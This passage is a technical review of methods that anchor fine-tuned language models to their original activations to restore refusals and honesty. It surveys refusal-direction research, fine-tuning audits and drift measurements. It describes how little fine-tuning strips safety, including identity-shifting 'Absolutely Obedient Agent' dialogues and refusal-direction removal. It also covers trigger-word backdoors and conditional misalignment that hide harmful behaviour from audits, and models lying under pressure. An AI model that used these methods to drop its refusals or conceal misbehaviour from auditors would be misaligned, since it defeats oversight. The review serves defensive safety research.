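# Anchoring fine-tuned language models to their original activations to restore refusal and honesty

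## What fine-tuning changes inside a model and what anchoring means

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a general chat model to medicine, law, finance or their own house style. That model has usually had safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and answer honestly. Fine-tuning can undo part of this training, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Anchoring methods aim to prevent or reverse that loss. They compare the fine-tuned model's internal states with those of the original, the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, and either keep them close to the original's or move them back toward it.

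*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was fine-tuned on reasoning problems mixed with ordinary dialogue. Its accuracy on new reasoning problems rose from 42% to 66%. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, rose from 6% to 61%, averaged over plain requests and several kinds of jailbreak (a prompt that disguises a harmful request to get past a refusal). A company in that position still has a copy of the old model, and the question is whether the old model's internal states can be used to restore the refusals without losing the gains in reasoning. The same question arises when a fine-tuned model starts to lie.

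### Activations, layers and weights

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation, or hidden state. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it:

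next activation = activation + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is usually called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers, where what one layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer deletes it. So a shift that fine-tuning causes in an early layer carries into later layers, as does a correction. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

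A model's weights are the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they are the same for every prompt. Its activations are the values those layers produce, and they exist only while the model runs on a particular text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes the activations by different amounts on different prompts. The original model has no single set of activations to restore, so anchoring always requires some text on which to compare the original and fine-tuned models.

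Many of the experiments on this subject use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B and A are thin matrices, so their product BA has low rank and can change the layer's output only along a few directions. A rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 numbers. B starts at zero, so training begins at the original model, and subtracting BA at any later time recovers it. This makes it easy to undo LoRA fine-tuning completely, but it is still hard to undo only the harmful part. LoRA also makes it easy to compare the fine-tuned model with the original, because one extra pass over the same text with BA switched off gives the original model's outputs and takes very little extra memory (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025, *In-Training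 Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*).

### The refusal direction

None of the thousands of numbers in an activation carries the label "refusal". Researchers look instead for a direction: a fixed combination of all the numbers that differs between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. The standard recipe, difference in means, is simple. Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, run the model on both, and record the activation at one layer and one token position near the end of each prompt. Average each set and subtract:

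r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 with the same direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The method yields one candidate for every layer and token position. They tested the candidates and preferred one whose removal stopped refusals on harmful prompts and whose addition caused refusals on harmless prompts.

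Projection is the operation that reads an activation h along this direction. Multiply h and r̂ entry by entry and add up the products, and the result is a single number, z = r̂ · h, the activation's refusal coordinate. The vector z r̂ is the part of h that lies along the refusal direction, and what remains is perpendicular to it. Three edits follow:

- removal: h − z r̂, which sets the refusal coordinate to zero
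- addition: h + α r̂, which raises it by a chosen amount α
- reset: h + (z₀ − z) r̂, which gives it the value z₀ that the original model has on the same text

Removing and adding the direction are both forms of steering, which edits activations while the model runs without changing the weights. Arditi and colleagues tested both on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models stopped refusing harmful instructions when the direction was removed and refused harmless ones when it was added. This is stronger evidence that the direction controls refusal than a difference in averages, because a direction could separate the two kinds of prompt without affecting the answer. They also wrote the removal permanently into the weights. The edited models kept most of their other abilities, but their accuracy fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.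 A drop on one test is weak evidence, but it suggests that refusal and truthfulness are not wholly separate inside these models.

Later results are more complicated. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of prompt, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. They compared the directions by cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, typical values were only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the eleven directions raised refusals by much the same amount on both harmful and harmless prompts, and which one they added mostly affected the style of the refusal. Removing directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that it had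 declined for reasons other than safety.

The literature review in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites one group that found cones of directions, each of which can control refusal. It cites another that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. Anchoring only one direction may therefore preserve only part of the refusal mechanism.

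Difference in means is still used, but with small variations that matter when comparing results. For instance, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B but sorts the prompts by whether the model refused them rather than by whether they were harmful.

### The general objective

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes a task loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the answers in the training examples. Anchoring during training adds a second term:

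total loss = task loss + λ × distance from the original model

The number λ sets how heavily training weighs closeness to the original activations against task performance. At λ = 0, the method is ordinary fine-tuning. As λ grows, the optimizer trades away more task performance for the same gain in closeness.

The effect of anchoring depends on how "distance" is defined. The oldest choice in language models is the KL penalty, which measures how far the two models' probabilities for the next token differ. It anchors the model's outputs but does not directly constrain its activations. Kaczér and colleagues point out that the penalty does not distinguish between kinds of behavior change, so it also hinders learning a task whose right answers look unlike anything the original model would produce. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) applies the idea only to the scores of particular tokens typical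 of refusals.

Full-state anchoring compares activations instead:

distance = ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the activation of the model in training, h₀ is the original model's activation on the same text, and the double bars denote length. This penalty comes from work on image models. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) used it to stop an image classifier from forgetting concepts outside its new task, and called the method LDIFS. They found that keeping activations close to the original model's worked much better than keeping weights close. This makes sense because weight changes of the same size can leave a model's behavior intact or alter it badly, depending on which weights change.

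A directional anchor keeps only part of that distance. Let P be the projection onto the chosen directions, so that Ph is the part of h lying along them. By Pythagoras, the full distance splits in two:

‖h − h₀‖² = ‖P(h − h₀)‖² + ‖(h − h₀) − P(h − h₀)‖²

Directional anchoring penalizes changes in the model's activations only along chosen directions, leaving them free to change in every other direction. The ProCon method of Du and colleagues anchors only the refusal coordinate z. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) anchors a small set of refusal directions.

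### Four choices

A method is largely settled once its designer has decided what to anchor, on which prompts, at which layers, and when.

The choice of prompts matters because measuring the distance from the original activations on the fine-tuning examples restrains the model exactly where it is supposed to learn. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) instead measures it on a handful of harmful questions, eight in the main experiments, which should not overlap with the user's task. This approach relies on the effect generalizing from those few questions to every dangerous request. Du and colleagues mix 1,000 safety examples into the benign training data, because benign data sit mostly on one side of the refusal direction and an anchor measured on them alone gives a weak signal.

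The sources differ on which layers to anchor. Mukhoti and colleagues found that preserving only the last layer did little to prevent forgetting, so they anchored several internal layers. Lu and colleagues anchor only the last layer. They argue that a model has many internal routes to a harmful answer, but every route must pass through the final activation, which determines the next token. The two positions are compatible because the aims differ. Retaining broad knowledge of the visual world requires preserving a lot of internal structure, whereas keeping a refusal to a given question requires only that the model still output it.

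Preservation methods prevent the loss during fine-tuning, while recovery methods bring the behavior back afterward. Only whoever runs the training can use preservation, as *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) notes of training-time defenses. A hospital that downloads a medical model from a public site has to rely on recovery. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recovery method called SPECTRA, which computes the refusal direction in the original model and builds it into the fine-tuned model's weights without further training. The edit adds to an activation's refusal coordinate in proportion to how strongly the activation resembles those that harmful prompts produce. This is a looser anchor than a reset because it pushes toward refusal without copying the original model's exact value.

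| Method | What it anchors | On which text | Layers | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, in Kaczér and colleagues | output probabilities | fine-tuning examples | outputs only | during |
| LDIFS, in Kaczér and colleagues | full state | fine-tuning examples | every fifth | during |
| Safety Bottleneck Regularization, in Lu and colleagues | full state of the last token | one to eight harmful prompts | last | during |
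| ProCon, in Du and colleagues | one refusal coordinate | fine-tuning examples, with or without safety examples | all | during |
| RefusalGuard, in Asif and Amiri | several refusal directions | fine-tuning examples | those that the training edits | during |
| SPECTRA, in Chhabra and colleagues | refusal direction | harmful prompts, to fix where the edit acts | a chosen layer | afterward |

If an anchor held the full state exactly at its original values, at every layer and on every possible input, the final activations would match those of the original model. Provided the last matrix had not changed, the next-token probabilities would match too, and fine-tuning would have no effect on the model's answers. A useful anchor must therefore leave some inputs or directions free, or pull on all of them with limited force.

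### A worked example in two dimensions

In a hypothetical model, activations have two coordinates, one for refusal and one for everything else. They average (4, 1) on harmful prompts and (0, 1) on harmless prompts. The difference in means is (4, 0), so the refusal direction, scaled to unit length, is r̂ = (1, 0).

Now the company fine-tunes the model. Suppose the task moves activations along the unit vector t = (−0.6, 0.8), and task performance grows in proportion to the distance moved in that direction. Training moves activations 5 units, a displacement of (−3, 4), so the activation for a harmful prompt moves from (4, 1) to (1, 5). Its refusal coordinate falls from 4 to 1 because t happens to have a negative refusal component, even though nothing in the training data concerned refusal.

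A full anchor returns the activation to (4, 1), which restores refusal but removes all 5 units of task gain. Resetting only the refusal coordinate gives (4, 5), which also restores refusal to its original strength but leaves a displacement of (0, 4) from the original activation. Along the task direction, this displacement is 0 × (−0.6) + 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 units, so 64% of the task gain remains.

The same calculation works for any pair of directions. Let θ be the angle between t and r̂. Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product t · r̂ equals cos θ. Resetting the refusal coordinate removes from each unit of task movement the part along r̂, leaving t − (cos θ) r̂. The progress that survives along t is

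share kept = t · (t − (cos θ) r̂) = 1 − cos² θ

In the example, cos θ is −0.6, so a reset keeps 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 of the task gain. Because the cosine is squared, slight overlaps have little effect. A reset removes 1% of the gain at a cosine of 0.1 and 81% at 0.9. Squaring also removes the sign, so for the same amount of overlap, a reset removes as much of the gain from a task that pushes toward refusal as from one that pushes away from it.

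Asif and Amiri define an interference score that fits this rule. It is the length of the part of a training update that lies along the refusal directions, divided by the length of the whole update. In the example, the score is 3/5, the absolute value of the cosine, and the share kept is 1 minus the square of the score. The score rose sharply when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, which is one sign that safety and task directions can overlap in real models.

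Anchoring several mutually perpendicular directions subtracts one squared cosine per direction from the share of the task that survives. Each added direction can protect more of the safety behavior, but it can never increase that share. Once the directions span the whole space, the squared cosines add up to 1 and none of the task survives, as with the full anchor.

A penalty with finite λ lands between these extremes. In this example, the task loss is the squared distance from (1, 5), the point training would reach without a penalty, and λ is 1. A full-state penalty then settles halfway, at (2.5, 3), and keeps 2.5 of the 5 units. A penalty on the refusal coordinate alone settles at (2.5, 5) and keeps 4.1. Both restore refusal to the same level, so the directional penalty is better in this toy model. That advantage depends on choosing the right direction. If refusal also depended on the second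 coordinate, the directional anchor would leave part of the damage in place and the full-state anchor would not.

Real models are not this linear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a technical note, explains that each layer adds its output to the stream, but that output depends nonlinearly on the layer's input. A vector added at one layer changes everything that later layers contribute, and no simple formula predicts the result. The note concludes that we should trust such edits only when measurements show that they work, since the architecture alone does not guarantee it. Resetting a coordinate to 4 in the middle of a network therefore may not produce the original refusal at the end, particularly if fine-tuning has also changed how later layers respond to that coordinate.

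Fine-tuning on a real task also doesn't shift every prompt's activations by the same vector. If it shifts medical questions one way and bomb-making questions another, anchoring only on harmful prompts could restore refusal with almost no loss in task performance, whatever the angle between the average directions. But both kinds of prompt pass through the same weights, which limits how differently fine-tuning can shift them.

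## Behavioral audits of the refusal and honesty that fine-tuning removes

In a behavioral audit, researchers ask a model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers, without looking at its activations. These audits provide most of the evidence on how much safety an anchor would have to preserve or restore.

### Harmful, identity-shifting and benign data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran the audit that later studies often refer back to. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B chat, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. The attack success rates below count only answers rated 5.

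| Training data | Amount | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 10 examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 100 examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Identity-shifting dialogues | 10 examples, ten epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (benign) | one epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | one epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

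An epoch is one pass through the training data. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, and for Llama it took five weight updates.

The identity-shifting examples contain nothing harmful. In ten handwritten dialogues, the model takes the name "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and either repeats that identity or agrees in a fixed phrase and then performs a harmless task. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. The test requests addressed the model by its new name. The original models refused all of these requests, so the training caused the rise in compliance, but the figures apply only to requests that use the new name.

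Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers, the kind of data an ordinary customer might use. Fine-tuning on them weakened refusal less, though larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the effect worse. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than others.

When fine-tuning on benign data, a model loses refusals as a side effect, which an anchor could in principle remove without affecting the task. Harmful examples directly teach the model to comply, so the anchor conflicts with the task loss.

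### How general the benign loss is

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning on benign data consistently lowers safety across repeated runs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, five times for each combination of model and dataset, and saved 150 checkpoints during training. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories that comes with its own judge model. Attack success rose substantially in all four combinations.

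As a control, they kept the questions from both datasets, replaced the human-written answers with answers from the original Llama model, and fine-tuned that model on its own output. Attack success ended only slightly above the original level, so most of the loss of refusal comes from the new content or format of the answers rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning. This fits the reasoning behind anchoring, since training a model on its own answers changes it little.

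The result did not hold for GPT-4o-mini, which became safer after fine-tuning on the same data through OpenAI's service. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards, which would hide the effects of the fine-tuning.

Later work from the same group suggests that the safety loss from benign fine-tuning is less uniform than it first appeared. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) chose the version of each model by task accuracy, as a practitioner would. After training on grade-school math problems, the share of unsafe answers changed by less than 2 percentage points in three of four models and fell from 27% to 8% in the fourth, Qwen3 4B. Averaged over settings, safety usually worsened in the first two epochs and then improved, whereas Fraser and colleagues found that it stayed worse or kept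 worsening. The studies used different judges and mostly different data, so it's hard to say which pattern is typical.

The effects of fine-tuning also vary with language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 harmless English question-and-answer pairs, translated them into eight languages, and fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They tested 357 models, including repeats and variants, in both English and the fine-tuning language.

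Before fine-tuning, Gemma 3 1B complied with 30% of unsafe English requests. It complied with 66% after training on the English data and 77% after training on the Hindi translation. These runs used aggressive training settings, but gentler settings still raised compliance to between 37% and 45%. The larger Gemma 3 4B barely changed in English after English training, but its Portuguese-trained version complied with four times as many unsafe Portuguese requests as the original. Qwen3 0.6B complied with fewer unsafe English requests after fine-tuning, but it also complied with fewer harmless ones, so the model may simply have got worse. Scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably track these changes.

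An anchor built from English prompts and tested on English prompts could therefore look successful while refusals in another language were failing.

### Emergent misalignment

These audits all concern models that do what a harmful user asks. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a different failure. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset that, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), pairs 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contain security flaws. The model then gave hostile or power-seeking answers to questions unrelated to code, while a control model trained on secure code did not.

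The rate was about 20% on eight questions but 6% on 48 that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team picked the eight afterward because the answers were interesting, so the lower figure is fairer.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and also measured refusal and honesty. Higher is better throughout:

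| Test | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Deception test accuracy | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Alignment score on 240 unfinished sentences | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |

The model's refusal rate hardly changed, but its accuracy on the deception test fell by almost half. It would have passed an audit that counted only refusals, and an anchor that restored only refusal would have changed little. The literature review in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) draws the same distinction between jailbroken models, which comply with harmful requests, and emergently misaligned models, which can keep refusing them but still volunteer harmful views elsewhere.

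How common the effect is depends on the model and the data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four large GPT and Qwen models it tested. But Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. When they trained on reckless medical advice instead, alignment scores fell in all 12. Part of this drop is unsurprising because the test includes questions about human safety, which the training data teach models to answer badly. Truthfulness, which is less related to the training task, fell in 7 of the 12.

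In the insecure-code runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average before the misalignment appeared. Stopping early avoided the problem in five of seven runs while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Anchoring has to be compared with this easy alternative as well as with unrestricted fine-tuning.

### Three failures called dishonesty

Researchers use "dishonesty" for at least three problems. A model may lie, contradicting what it otherwise treats as true. It may bluff, giving a confident answer to a question it cannot answer. Or it may conceal something it learned in training, so that ordinary questions do not reveal it. A model can have any one of these problems without the others, and fixing one may not help with the rest.

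#### Lying, and the MASK benchmark

Most tests of truthfulness cannot tell a lie from a mistake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that can. It has about 1,500 examples, each centered on a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The procedure collects two things from the model and compares them:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by asking for a press statement that the truth would spoil. The answer is the model's statement, S.
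2. Neutral questions ask about the same fact three times, with two more indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B.
3. A judge model translates each answer into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values with each other and with the truth, T.

The model lies if its statement S differs from its belief B, and it is inaccurate if B differs from the truth T. For example, a model lies if it gives the true poverty rate, 11.4%, when asked plainly but writes 4% in a politician's press release. If it also says 4% when asked plainly, it is wrong but honest. "Belief" here means only a consistent answer given without pressure, which leaves open whether a language model believes anything in the human sense.

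Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A change in accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has begun to lie.

Under pressure, GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the ten models in the main comparison, lied on 26.6%. Newer models may do better, but anchoring uses the original model as its target, so if that model lies under pressure, restoring its activations also restores the lying.

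MASK's honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies. Evasive answers do not count as lies, and neither do cases where the model has no consistent belief. A model could therefore score higher after fine-tuning because it had become evasive or confused, and a method that restores refusals could raise the score without making the model more willing to tell the truth. Ren and colleagues report honest, evasive and lying answers separately, which guards against misreading the score. Their automated pipeline agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a validation sample, so differences of a few points should be interpreted cautiously.

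The MASK benchmark covers six kinds of pressure, including pressure to repeat an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, and mislead a user about facts the model received privately, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). All six test for false statements, so MASK does not measure deception by omission.

#### Bluffing

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer when they should admit ignorance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and then asked it about things no one could know, including concepts that do not exist. Honesty fell substantially during training. Afterward, the model declined questions about non-existent concepts only 14 percentage points more often than comparable answerable ones.

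The training answers may be part of the cause. If they contain facts the model never learned, imitating them teaches it to state things it does not know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this by rewriting training answers to keep only claims that the model could consistently recall before fine-tuning. The model fabricated less and got better at declining unanswerable questions. However, their starting models had not had chat or safety training, so the results are evidence about what causes fabrication but do not measure how much honesty a finished chat model loses.

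#### Concealment

Qi and colleagues showed that an audit can easily miss a trained behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with three "magic words" added to each request, and on 100 ordinary refusals. The resulting model's attack success rate was 4.2% on plain requests, close to the original's 1.8%, but 63.3% on requests with the magic words.

Misalignment can also be hidden without a planted trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on the standard questions whatever the mixture. It gave misaligned answers under a system prompt about coding, and did so more often when the training data contained a larger share of insecure code. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. An auditor who asks only the standard questions would miss this misalignment,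 even if the model has no intention to deceive.

#### Honesty after ordinary fine-tuning

Few audits measure honesty after benign fine-tuning, and their results conflict. Shi and colleagues found more bluffing after training on ordinary factual questions. In Schreiber and Goldstein's control, training GPT-4o on secure code raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 7.5 points and left the deception test almost unchanged. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used Alpaca as a control while training models to be more honest, and training on Alpaca alone produced high honesty scores. MASK honesty scores fall after training on risky financial advice, but that data is bad by design. The evidence that benign fine-tuning weakens refusal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes models lie.

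### How the measurement changes the loss

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to look for stock phrases. Kaczér and colleagues filtered training data with a rule that looks for words like "sorry", "apologize" and "cannot" among the first ten words of an answer. Such a rule can miss refusals, as an example from Fraser and colleagues shows. Asked to insult Asian students, a fine-tuned Llama model told the user that they were xenophobic and should be ashamed. The SORRY-Bench judge counted this as a refusal, but a rule based on those three words would have counted it as compliance, because the answer contains none of them. On another run with the same prompt, the model produced a racist tirade.

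Judge models handle that case better but make other mistakes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, after which it often replied to safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of these harmless replies unsafe, and the measured rate of unsafe answers rose from 27% to 49%. Much of this apparent loss of safety came from the model losing its ability to write sentences. The researchers recommend measuring the coherence of answers alongside their safety.

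Judges also differ in what they measure. The SORRY-Bench judge measures whether the model complied, while Llama Guard measures whether the answer is harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca, compliance rose between the first and fifth epochs while harmfulness fell. A paper that used only one of these judges could report either trend, depending on which judge it used.

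The choice of prompts can also reverse a result. After math training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset, even though the same judge scored both.

Then there is chance. A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, runs that differed only in their seed gave attack success rates from 73% to 82%. The limited number of prompts adds uncertainty of its own. For a measured rate p on n prompts, the standard error is

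√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.78 and n = 440, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly ±4 points. The increase from 2% to 89% that Qi and colleagues reported is far too large to be sampling error of this size. But if a safety method lowers attack success by 5 points in a single run, the drop may be due to chance.

The measured loss of honesty also depends on the baseline. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, training on insecure code lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 19.5 points compared with training on secure code, but by only 12 points compared with the original model, because training on secure code had raised the score. The 19.5-point difference isolates the effect of the insecure answers, while the 12-point difference is the loss that anchoring to the original model could restore.

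### Erased, or no longer triggered

Suppose a model refused 99% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and refuses 60% afterward. Training may have damaged the mechanism that produces refusals, or the mechanism may be intact but no longer triggered by some of the requests. Either could cause the same drop, so the refusal rate alone can't show which happened.

Some behavioral results favor the second account. Qi and colleagues' model with the magic words still refused requests that lacked them, which shows that much of its refusal behavior had survived. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety often recovered during further training on benign tasks. That would be odd if the first epochs had erased it, though they say the cause is unclear. Shi and colleagues found that honesty rebounded after only 60 steps of training on honest answers. But speed is weak evidence, because five steps were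 enough to remove many of Llama 2's refusals, so a behavior that returns quickly might have been learned again rather than recovered.

If the refusal mechanism is intact after fine-tuning, moving activations back to where they used to trigger it should restore refusals, but if it is damaged, the model may need retraining or its old weights. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the model's internal activity.

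## Measurements of what moves and what survives inside the model

Researchers can measure damage to refusal inside a model in two ways. They can take the original model's refusal direction and measure how much of it remains in the fine-tuned model's activations, or they can compute a new direction from the fine-tuned model and measure how far it has turned from the original. Papers call both changes "drift", but either can be large while the other is small, and confusing them makes some compatible results look contradictory.

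### How far the refusal direction turns

Du and colleagues recompute the direction at checkpoints during training and compare it with the original by cosine:

cos θ = (r₀ · r_t) / (‖r₀‖ ‖r_t‖)

Here r₀ is the original model's difference in means at a given layer, and r_t is the same quantity at checkpoint t.

Du and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B for ten epochs on their mix of reasoning problems and dialogue. In all three models, the direction kept turning during training. It turned most sharply in the first epoch and only a little in the last five. They suggest that the high task loss at the start of training causes large weight updates, which turn the direction quickly. In the two Llama models, the direction turned more in deeper layers. In Qwen2, it turned most in the middle layers, although it also turned a lot in the deep layers.

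In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of models that write code, fine-tuning on harmful data turned directions related to harmfulness by an average of 54.4°, a cosine of about 0.58.

It is easy to misread these numbers, because a difference in means responds only to a difference in how the two kinds of prompt move:

r_t − r₀ = (average shift of harmful prompts) − (average shift of harmless prompts)

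In the two-dimensional model from the worked example, fine-tuning moves a harmful prompt's activation from (4, 1) to (1, 5). If it moves harmless prompts by the same amount, from (0, 1) to (−3, 5), the difference between the averages is still (4, 0). The cosine between the old and new differences is exactly 1, even though the refusal coordinate on harmful prompts has fallen from 4 to 1. If harmful prompts instead move from (4, 1) to (4, 5) and harmless ones do not move, the new difference is (4, 4) and the cosine drops to 0.71, but the refusal coordinate on harmful prompts is still 4. The direction changes only because harmful prompts now also differ from harmless ones in the second coordinate.

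### The refusal cone

Asif and Amiri measure both kinds of change, and they replace the single refusal direction with a refusal cone. They take k perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_k that influence refusal in the original model. The cone contains every combination

α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + α_k b_k, with every α at least 0

With two directions, this is a quarter of a plane. The condition on α matters because moving against a refusal direction weakens refusal, so a vector with a negative α falls outside the cone. Their main measures ignore this condition, however, and use the whole subspace that the directions span:

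- Projected magnitude is the length of the part of a harmful prompt's activation that lies in the original subspace.
- Alignment is that length divided by the length of the whole activation.
- Cone drift compares the original subspace with one recomputed from the fine-tuned model. It equals 1 minus the average cosine of the angles between them, so it is 0 if the two coincide.
- Interference is the score from the worked example, now taken over the whole original subspace.

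They tracked all four in Llama 3.1 8B during ordinary fine-tuning, with projected magnitude scaled to start at 1:

| Checkpoint | Alignment | Projected magnitude | Cone drift | Interference | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 1000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

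Asif and Amiri use these figures to support their account of how training on ten harmful examples affects a model. But they do not name the training data beside the table, and 41% is well below the 69% to 75% they report for LoRA after ten harmful examples. The last row matches their values for ReFT, a method that trains small edits to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged, so the different training method may explain the gap.

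Alignment and projected magnitude are nearly the same measurement. Both fell to a little under 70% of their starting values, so the overall length of the activations barely changed. The starting alignment of 0.91 is surprisingly high. Its square is 0.83, so the four directions in the cone would account for 83% of the squared length of an activation with 4,096 numbers, which also has to represent the topic and wording of the prompt. The decline in alignment is probably more informative than its absolute value.

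Fine-tuning also made the cone lopsided. In the original model, harmful prompts activated the four directions about equally, with average shares between 0.24 and 0.26. After fine-tuning, the first direction's share was 0.46 and the fourth's only 0.14. Asif and Amiri argue that this makes refusal more brittle, since a small change along one direction now matters more. Among the five layers they measured, all the damage was worst at layer 16, with less at layers 8 and 24. Du and colleagues instead found that drift grew steadily with depth in Llama models, so there is no general rule about which layers drift most.

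By the rule from the worked example, an interference score of 0.46 means that resetting the refusal subspace would remove only about a fifth of the progress on the task (0.46² ≈ 0.21), assuming that the model behaves linearly.

Interference may not be necessary for the damage either. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 benign examples whose training gradients conflicted least with safety, meaning that they least resembled those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on them still raised attack success to between 53% and 55% in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with between 63% and 83% for random benign examples. Minimizing conflict with safety therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it. These results are not strictly comparable with Asif and Amiri's, because Guo, Chen and colleagues used weight gradients, while Asif and Amiri measured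 changes in activations.

### Where the signal gets lost

Fine-tuning could weaken the refusal signal at a layer by changing that layer's own weights or by changing the inputs it receives from earlier layers. Chhabra and colleagues separated these effects in a medical version of Llama 2 7B. They ran the original and the medical model on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and examined layer 13.

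They began with separation, which measures how well a direction distinguishes the two kinds of prompt:

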